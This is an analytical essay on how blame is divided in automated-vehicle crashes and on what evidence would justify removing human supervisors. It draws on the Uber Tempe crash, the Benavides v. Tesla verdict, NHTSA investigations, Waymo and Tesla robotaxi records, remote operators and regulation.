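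The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman said Uber had also shown "complacency" by removing the second operator because the tests were going well.

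The timeline alone doesn't justify ranking one probable cause above several contributing ones. The pedestrian would probably have lived if the operator had been watching, if Volvo's automatic braking had been on, or if the software had kept track of her path. Marginal contributions like these can add up to more than 100%. The NTSB doesn't use percentages or assign fault or blame. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

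The NTSB found failures by both the operator and Uber, but only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber quickly reached a financial settlement with the victim's family.

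### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility very differently. On 25 April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in a 2019 Model S dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend.

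In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% for the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to the Chinese news article *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

If $43 million is 33% of the compensation, the total is about $130 million and the driver's share is about $87 million. The party with a third of the responsibility still owes far more than the driver, because its $243 million includes $200 million in punitive damages. Compensation is divided according to each party's share of responsibility, while punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so the $243 million doesn't measure how far Autopilot caused the crash.

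The plaintiffs argue that Tesla misled the driver about the safety of Autopilot and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla argued at trial that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's braking. Juries don't publish their reasoning, but this one evidently accepted part of each side's account. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supports" it.

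Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not any defect, caused the collision.

However, recklessness and a defect can both cause the same crash. The driver was plainly reckless, but the jury also had to consider whether he would have bent down at 62 mph if the car had not been steering. If he would have, Tesla's design and marketing made little difference to his attention. If he bent down because he trusted Autopilot, his recklessness was partly a result of the product. The car's log can't resolve this question because it doesn't record what he believed.

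Tesla's supporters are also challenging the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". But a driver's larger share of the responsibility for a crash doesn't show that the manufacturer behaved well, just as Uber's failures didn't excuse its operator. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, bears directly on whether the company deserves punishment.

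The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The punitive award is about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, so a limit based on that share would cut the award to about $129 million. The limit would have no effect if the court applied it to the full $130 million in compensation, because the punitive award is only about 1.5 times that amount.

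*Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association argues the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. The objection would be strong if carmakers had no influence over how carefully people supervise. NHTSA had already examined whether they have such influence in the case of Autopilot.

### Hundreds of Autopilot crashes

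NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. As NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) explains, it set aside 489, for instance because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or there was too little data. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.
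- In 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently without meaning to, and the car left the road.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 frontal crashes for which the agency could measure it.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
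| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, or 54%. NHTSA could also determine how drivers responded in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

The crashes with ten seconds of visibility are hard to explain without inattention or a badly mistaken belief that the car would cope. The crashes with two to five seconds are less clear. In the stopped-lorry example, a supervisor travelling at 70 mph had to recognise the danger at least 3.7 seconds before impact, though at lower speeds two or three seconds could have been plenty. Some drivers in this group may have been watching but waited too long for the car to brake.

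These figures do not show how often Autopilot drivers in general stopped paying attention, or how often they caught the system's errors. NHTSA studied crashes, so it left out every driver who looked up and braked in time. If 99 drivers in 100 catch an error, only the hundredth will appear in the table, and that driver may well have been looking at a phone.

NHTSA based its case against the design on other evidence. Drivers had these crashes while satisfying Tesla's engagement checks, so the checks didn't ensure that they were watching. When drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Competing systems that NHTSA tested allowed the correction and then resumed steering. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it could lead drivers to think they were not in control.

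The accidental override crashes show how hard it can be to say who was driving. The driver's pressure on the wheel had switched off the automated steering, but the cruise control kept the car moving. The driver believed the machine was steering when nobody was. NHTSA analyzed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. A finding that blames the driver for switching off the steering correctly describes the action but leaves out the confusing design.

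NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do led to foreseeable misuse. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and reduce confusion about which functions were on. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another to check whether the recall had worked.

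NHTSA found that attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes, and also that Tesla had done too little to keep drivers attentive. The first finding concerns the driver's duty to watch the road, and the second concerns the manufacturer's duty to design for people who will predictably fail to do so.

### What NHTSA is asking about FSD

NHTSA is applying the same kind of analysis to Full Self-Driving. In October 2024, after four crashes, it opened an investigation into how the system performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one crash, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that it now covers nine crashes and 3.2 million cars.

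The system has software that should detect when its cameras can't see well and warn the driver. According to Land Line, NHTSA found that in these crashes the software gave no alert until just before impact. In several cases the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla says a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes, but NHTSA has found failures before and after updates. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* says regulators believe more crashes have occurred than have been reported.

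Fog and glare also make it harder for the driver to see, so a supervisor may have much less time to react than in the Autopilot crashes. Suppose glare hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the driver until two seconds before impact. A late warning then matters a great deal, because an earlier one could have prompted the driver to slow down before the pedestrian became visible. But if the glare affected only the camera and the driver could see the pedestrian clearly the whole time, the driver had a chance to act without a warning.

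Another investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. The driver can usually see the light but has difficulty telling whether the car will stop for it. An investigator would therefore need to establish when the car should have begun to slow down, as in the lorry example.

### Whom the public blames

Jurors and voters rarely have a second-by-second timeline, and experiments suggest that they tend to blame the driver. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (*Scientific Reports*), participants attributed responsibility to the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer, but put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

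The participants had therefore understood that automation slows drivers' reactions but given this little weight. Telling jurors that this happens may not be enough to change a verdict if they already believe it and consider the driver responsible anyway.

Awad and colleagues based the finding about shared errors, mentioned earlier, on hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and a second could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Awad and colleagues worried that the public and juries would react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

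The Benavides jury put most of the responsibility on the driver, as these experiments would predict, but it also reacted strongly against the manufacturer, awarding $200 million in punitive damages. One verdict can't confirm or refute the experiments, and the jurors heard weeks of evidence that study participants never see. The driver in that case was also groping for his phone, whereas the *Scientific Reports* study was about crashes that the driver could not reasonably have avoided.

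### The moral crumple zone

Such drivers can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human closest to a failing system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft.

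Tempe fits the description in one respect, because the operator is the only person with a criminal record for the crash, even though Uber had removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's braking and designed a silent one-second delay. The usual reply is that she had accepted the duty to supervise. Uber had paid and trained her to do it, and she knew the rule against phones. An owner who switches on a Level 2 system accepts a similar duty, even if no one pays or trains them.

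That reply is sound when the person could have done what the duty required. The Tempe operator had at least two seconds to respond, and probably closer to three, so her sentence doesn't make her merely a scapegoat. The reply fails for a case like the tight bend in Paula and colleagues' study, where drivers had less than a second to respond. If a real driver had hit someone there, it would be unfair to say that they had agreed to prevent it, because no one can take on a duty to react faster than people can.

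Between these cases are drivers who could have acted in time if they had been watching, but had stopped watching because the machine had worked well for months. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, discusses one of them. In March 2018 the driver of a Tesla Model X died in Mountain View, California, when his car hit a damaged crash barrier. He had been playing a game on his phone with Autopilot on, and the NTSB included distraction in the probable cause.

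CIEHF considers "distraction" the wrong word, because a person has to be doing a task before something can distract them from it. It describes the driver as inattentive instead, and says an investigator should find out why. NTSB had ruled out the driver's familiarity with the car as a factor, but CIEHF replies that familiarity may have made him trust the system too much. CIEHF still faults him for neglecting his responsibility to monitor the road.

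Dividing responsibility between the driver and the company is more useful than choosing one of them. Blaming the driver can be correct but do little to prevent the next crash, because the next driver will be someone else with the same car. The company can change every car at once. A finding about duty should therefore cover both any failure by the driver and what the designer knew about how often drivers fail in that way. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones before the crash, so it had reason to expect that another would.

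### Blame for crashes and credit for safe miles

In the model fleet used earlier, the machine made 20 errors over 10 million miles that would have caused crashes without intervention, and supervisors caught 18 of them. Suppose the company blames the supervisors for the two crashes that did happen, because they should have been watching, and then advertises the 10 million miles as proof of how well its machine drives. The company is being inconsistent, because it holds supervisors responsible for the errors they missed but credits the machine when they caught its errors.

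If catching errors is the supervisor's job, the supervisor deserves credit for the 18 caught as well as blame for the two missed. A critic would make the opposite mistake by blaming both crashes entirely on the machine, on the grounds that nobody can supervise reliably, and then crediting vigilant drivers for all the safe miles. If drivers can't supervise reliably, they can't be the reason for most of those miles.

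The law has good reasons to treat blame and credit differently. Nobody receives damages for an accident that didn't happen. Courts ask whether a person met a duty on one occasion, so a driver who has caught 18 of the system's errors is still responsible for killing someone by looking at a phone during the nineteenth.

An estimate of how safely the machine drives should not leave out crashes because the operator was at fault. Tesla's fleet comparison is fair in this respect, because it counts crashes regardless of fault. The "due to" wording in its claim about the European engineering fleet is harder to defend if it leaves out crashes in which the operator made the mistake. An estimate that excludes those crashes must also add the crashes that operators prevented. In the model fleet, leaving out the two crashes as human failures would give the machine no crashes, but without the humans it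 would have had 20.

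## Judging whether the supervisor can be removed

The model fleet's two crashes in 10 million miles would not justify taking its supervisors out. Before doing that, a company needs four kinds of evidence:

1. Replays of the supervisors' interventions show a low rate of would-be crashes.
2. Tests show that the car stops safely when it cannot continue.
3. The company removes supervisors in stages, and the results of each stage match its predictions.
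4. The cars build up a driverless record that compares well with human driving.

The company can gather the first two while somebody is still in the car. Gathering the third and fourth puts the public at some risk, so it should come only after the first two.

### A bad supervised record is more informative than a good one

Removing the supervisor can prevent only the crashes the supervisor caused. If the car keeps driving the same roads in the same way, the machine's crash rate alone is therefore at least the joint rate minus those crashes. For example, if a fleet with supervisors aboard crashes 16 times per million miles and the supervisors caused one of those crashes, the machine alone would crash at least 15 times per million miles.

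A high crash rate with a supervisor aboard is a good reason to keep the supervisor. A low rate isn't enough reason to remove them, because vigilant supervisors can keep the rate low even if the machine is bad. A low rate therefore puts no useful upper limit on how often the machine would crash alone.

### What to test while someone is still in the car

Replay supplies the missing maximum only if the company uses the upper end of the estimate's interval. In the earlier example, 100 replays gave an estimate of 60 prevented contacts per million miles, with an interval that ran up to 170. If human drivers have 100 comparable contacts per million miles, the machine looks good enough at 60 but not at 170. With 1,000 replays the upper end fell to 85, and the machine would pass, provided the fleet had few real contacts to add to that figure and the simulator was sound.

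The company also has to test what the car does when it can't go on and nobody can take over. On a test track, engineers can block a camera or cut power to one of the car's computers and watch what happens.

Even rare failures matter. If the machine can't continue and has to stop once every 10,000 miles, and one in 200 of these stops ends in a crash, the stops alone cause 0.5 crashes per million miles, more than the manual rate of 0.40 in the earlier example. To keep the crash rate from stops below 0.04, no more than one stop in 2,500 could end in a crash. By the rule of three, it would take about 7,500 test stops without a crash to show that.

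Where the car stops also matters, because a car that halts in a traffic lane may protect its passengers but block an ambulance. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services, according to Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). Crash statistics don't include these incidents, or cases where cars block bike lanes or pass school buses.

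### Removing supervisors in stages

A company can start by removing the supervisors from a few cars on slow streets in good weather. It should decide beforehand how many contacts would make it put the supervisors back.

Suppose replay predicts 7.5 contacts per million miles, the estimate for Waymo's cars in 2019. The company then expects 1.5 contacts over a first stage of 200,000 miles, and it plans to stop at the fifth. If the prediction is right, the company has a 2% chance of stopping needlessly. If the true rate is five times the prediction, it has an 87% chance of reaching five contacts and stopping. With a stage half as long and a limit of four contacts, the chance of stopping at that higher rate would be about 50%.

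This works because most contacts are minor. Nobody could run such a trial with deaths as the outcome. The next stage also needs its own test, because a clean record on quiet streets in daylight is poor evidence of safety at a wet junction at night.

### How many driverless miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by mileage alone. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

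A fleet that size could still have deaths even if it were safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how many miles it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below that of human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
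| Injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Far fewer miles are needed when the outcome is common or the improvement is large. If a car has 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 580 million miles should be enough to show that it has fewer. For the same reduction in injuries, about 8 million miles should be enough.

Companies therefore test rates of injuries and airbag deployments first and hope that deaths follow the same pattern, but they may not. A car that never hits a parked van could still fail to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road, and that failure would barely affect its total number of crashes. Serious injuries are useful to measure because they are more common than deaths, and their causes are closer to those of deaths than the causes of minor crashes are.

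### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record in the United States. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). An earlier comparison covering 127 million miles showed that Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries than human drivers (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). Streetsblog USA cites an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes.

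Chance can't explain reductions of this size over so many miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had nearly 100 injuries in 127 million miles. But 200 million miles is too few to show a reduction in deaths, because human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

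The size of the reductions also depends on the human benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues built Waymo's benchmarks from police-reported crashes. People don't report every minor crash to the police, but a robotaxi company has to report its own, so an uncorrected comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are. Analysts can correct for missing reports, but the correction is an estimate. The correction matters least for serious injuries, which the police usually hear about.

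*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, however, lists several objections to robotaxi safety claims. Human benchmarks can be weak, especially those that use data from the Covid years. The software keeps changing, so the total mileage covers many versions. Good results in one city don't prove that the cars will do well in another. Robotaxis also drive some of their miles empty, with no occupants who could be injured.

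The last objection probably changes the result only a little. Suppose the car is empty for 40% of its miles, and half of all injury crashes hurt only the car's own occupants. Empty driving would then cut injury crashes by 20% even if the car drove no more safely. Correcting for this would change an 80% reduction to 75%.

Waymo's cars also make mistakes that nobody is there to catch. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) mentions a recall of more than 1,200 driverless Waymo cars over software that made them hit chains, gates and other barriers. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. With no one at the controls, these collisions appear in the record, whereas a supervisor's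 successful intervention would have kept them out of it.

### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors aboard

Tesla's service in Austin began in June 2025 with a human monitor in each car. In about its first four months, the fleet drove 250,000 miles and crashed about once every 62,500 miles. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, pointed out that there were no data on how often the monitors had prevented a crash.

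By February 2026 the count had risen to 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January, so nearly all of those miles were driven with a monitor aboard. Gioino compares this rate with Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and concludes that the robotaxis crashed four times as often. Tesla did not respond to her request for comment.

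The comparison uses two different definitions of a crash. Tesla's figure leaves out impacts that change the car's speed by less than 5 mph, whereas robotaxi companies report much gentler contacts. Of the five crashes that Tesla had just reported, two involved a car backing into something at 1 or 2 mph. In the third, the car collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph, and in the fourth, a bus and a stationary car collided. Only the fifth, a 17 mph collision with a fixed object, clearly meets Tesla's definition. If one to three of these five would count, and the other nine crashes were similar, the robotaxis had three to eight comparable collisions, while human drivers would have had about 3.5.

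A benchmark that includes small bumps also makes it hard to defend the claim that Tesla's monitored robotaxis are "four times worse" than human drivers. Chen and Shladover's Uber drivers in San Francisco had 15.5 crashes per million miles, while the robotaxis had 17.5. San Francisco is harder to drive in than most of Austin, so this comparison doesn't show that the robotaxis are as safe as human drivers.

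The crash record was still a warning. At least one of the 14 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. Excluding that one, the minimum rate for the machine alone is about 16 crashes per million miles, because it omits any crashes the monitors prevented. They could have prevented none, or ten for every crash that happened. An outsider would have needed a log of the monitors' interventions to judge whether the cars were ready.

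### Tesla's robotaxis after the monitors left

Later counts allow a rough comparison of the two periods. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data since July 2025, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars drove nearly 2 million miles through September.

| Fleet | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
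|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 |
| Tesla driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | nearly 2 million | 12 |
| Waymo driverless, to autumn 2025 | 1,267 | 125 million | 10 |

The driverless cars crashed less often than the monitored ones, but that doesn't mean the monitors were useless. The 95% intervals overlap widely (10 to 29 for the monitored cars, 8 to 18 for the driverless ones). Tesla also chose which streets to open without monitors, and it changed the software in between. The Waymo row, from Electrek's figures, is only a rough guide because the cities differ.

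Tesla's driverless cars probably crashed less often per mile in August and September than in the three months before, even though the number of crashes rose. Motorhead describes a surge, from three crashes a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was growing fast. In July, Tesla reported that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles. The nine crashes through July, over roughly that distance, work out to about 24 per million miles. The 15 in August and September, over roughly the next 1.5 million miles, work out to about 10 per million.

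Nobody outside Tesla can do the same for the monitored cars after January, because their mileage is missing. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains that Tesla's safety report covers only driverless miles and omits the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars still need a safety driver. In December the company claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that included supervised driving. Tesla's counter showed about 3.6 million on 25 October and was rising by about 75,000 a day, so the driverless fleet would have had to more than double its daily distance to reach 10 million by the time of the claim.

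### Tesla's claim of zero injuries

Tesla's answer to the crash counts is that its robotaxis have had "zero notable incidents", as its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, claimed in July. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, he said that any reported incidents involved other road users hitting stationary robotaxis. But in Houston in May, a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a tree stump, which doesn't fit his account unless Tesla left that trip out of its unsupervised miles.

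According to Tesla's safety report, its cars drove 3.1 million miles with no employee aboard from 22 January to 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) compares the results with Tesla's estimates for human drivers over the same distance.

| Outcome | Robotaxis | Human drivers, by Tesla's estimate | Upper bound for the robotaxis, compared with human drivers |
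|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with injuries | 0 | 9.1 | 0.33 times |
| Airbag deployments | 0 | 4.1 | 0.73 times |
| Pedestrians or cyclists hit | 0 | 0.52 | 5.8 times |

The last column applies the rule of three. If the estimates for human drivers are right, the first two results are good evidence that the robotaxis do better. The third is compatible with robotaxis hitting pedestrians and cyclists nearly six times as often as human drivers do.

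But Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It gives the example of a crash it left out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Leaving out such crashes is fair only if Tesla filtered the human figure of 9.1 in the same way.

The airbag estimate, at 1.3 per million miles, is also a lenient benchmark for the robotaxis. Tesla's owners, driving manually with active safety features, had 0.76 major collisions per million miles on urban collectors and 1.0 on local roads. At those rates, they would have had two or three major collisions over the same distance. A fleet that was no safer would have a 5 to 9% chance of having none.

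The robotaxis also drove mostly in easy conditions. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), citing Electrek's analysis, reports that they operate mainly at low speed in limited areas and stay off highways. In the 43 crash reports, the highest speed before impact was 29 mph and the median was 1 mph. Only 113,000 of the 3.1 million miles were in rain, and only 46,000 were in Miami. Human drivers would probably have had no airbag deployments over either distance, so zero deployments would be very weak evidence that the robotaxis are safe in rain or in Miami.

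The crash record of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seater, is split between two databases. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, explains that eight Cybercabs had crashed by mid-November, four of them driverless and four with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. Tesla reported the supervised crashes as Level 2, in a separate federal database, and withheld the descriptions. The driverless cars had minor scrapes at 5 mph or less or were hit by others, while one of the supervised cars crashed at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Anyone judging whether the Cybercab is ready for highways without a supervisor would most need the descriptions that Tesla withheld.

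### When the supervisor moves to a control room

A driverless car can still rely on people, and their effect on its crash record depends on whether they advise the car or drive it.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had not used remote driving. Its remote staff make suggestions, which the car can accept or reject. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, Waymo described one exception, in which a trained employee can move a stuck car forward at up to 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to clear a lane. Waymo said it had done this only in training.

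Without remote advice, most cars that request it would stay where they were. Removing the advisers would therefore block many more lanes but perhaps cause few extra crashes. Bad advice can still contribute to a crash, but only if the machine accepts it.

Tesla's remote operators can take over the driving, and no second party checks what they do. They have been in control in at least five crashes:

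| Date and place | What the remote operator was doing | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that the monitor couldn't get going | A kerb and a metal fence, at 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping the car find its way | A construction barrier, at 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Guiding the car out of a dead-end road | A tree stump, after going onto a grassy slope |
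| August 2026, Dallas | Driving between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV, at 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Driving down an alley between a pole and a dumpster | The dumpster, at 1 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two cars also had a monitor aboard, so a second supervisor did not prevent those crashes. The Houston crash was the first that Tesla formally coded as remote operation, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Motorhead found that Tesla reported all five with its automated system "verified engaged", though a person was driving according to the descriptions. Motorhead also counted more than 2,700 crash reports filed since 2021 by Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, none of which describes a remote operator driving.

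Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision. That is inevitable in a database that contains only crashes, so it isn't evidence that remote driving usually goes wrong. Five minor collisions in 50,000 takeovers would be a good record, but five in 100 would be a terrible one. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over.

These crashes belong in the service's record, and Tesla includes them in its safety report. An analyst studying the machine should count them separately and ask why the car needed help. In four of the five, it had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. Getting stuck safely is a different kind of error from driving into a fence, and the remote operator turned that error into a crash.

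### How many people a driverless fleet needs

The best-known disclosed rate of remote intervention comes from Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company. In 2023 its cars in San Francisco triggered one every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, and staff answered 98% of requests within three seconds. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* cites both figures. Three seconds is quick for a car that has stopped to wait for advice, but too slow for an error like the one in the left-turn near-miss, where the driver had to reach the brake in 1.2 seconds.

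A company can work out how many staff it needs from a standard formula for telephone exchanges, which the study also uses. Let a be the average number of cars that need help at the same time and k the number of operators. The share of requests that find every operator busy is:

P = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Suppose 100 cars average 12 mph, each needs help every 4 miles, and each request takes a minute. That makes 300 requests an hour, so on average five cars need help at any moment. With five operators, nobody is free for 28% of requests, compared with 1.8% with ten operators and about one in 6,000 with 15. If two such fleets share 20 operators instead of having ten each, the figure falls from 1.8% to 0.2%, because the two fleets are rarely busy at the same moment.

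The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. A power cut that switches off a city's traffic lights could make every car there request help at once, and the city's spare operators would soon all be busy.

The study applies this idea to cars joining California highways. It simulated one day of traffic, 1 August 2018, at 1,097 merge points in three counties. An operator had to watch a merge if the merging car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds. When a quarter of the vehicles in Los Angeles County were automated, the busiest moment required 32 operators. Supervising every automated car for its whole time on the highway would have required 5,067 operators.

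In all three counties, remote supervision of merges cut the number of people needed by more than 99%. Connected cars that shared their plans and made room for each other usually reduced that number further. In Los Angeles, with three-quarters of vehicles automated, the peak number of operators fell from 67 to 38.

These figures estimate how many operators are needed, not how many crashes they would prevent. The study counts a merge as supervised if an operator is free, and does not estimate how often that operator would catch an error. It also leaves out breaks and the time operators need between tasks. Merging suits remote supervision because the car can predict where the next merge will be and request an operator in advance. It can't do that for a pedestrian it has failed to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that a company could replace in-car supervisors with one-hundredth as many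 remote ones.

### What regulators ask for

California uses permits to control when a company can remove the safety driver. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer a commercial driverless service. Waymo and Zoox can carry paying passengers there without a driver, but Tesla can't.

The reports that replaced the state's disengagement counts would include some remote driving, since they cover stuck cars that a person has to drive. They would leave out cases where a car stops, gets advice and continues by itself, however often that happens.

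No federal agency has to approve a driverless system before a company removes the supervisor from an otherwise legal car. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, by requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and ordering a recall if it finds a defect. The crash form has a code for a remote operator, but Motorhead found that Tesla had not used it in two of the five cases, where only the written descriptions mentioned remote operation. The reporting order doesn't cover remote sessions or interventions that ended without a crash.

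In July 2026, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Streetsblog USA argues that the standards should define what a remote helper may authorize and require companies to log what helpers authorize. That would be a useful start, but an internal log won't help outsiders unless the company must also report how often people step in and how many cars each person covers.

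The European Union currently limits driverless vehicles to 1,500 of any one model a year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. A cap limits the harm if the evidence gathered before removing the supervisor was wrong, and it allows time for a record of driverless driving to build up. But it also slows the growth of that record. 1,500 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need nearly four years to cover 275 million miles.
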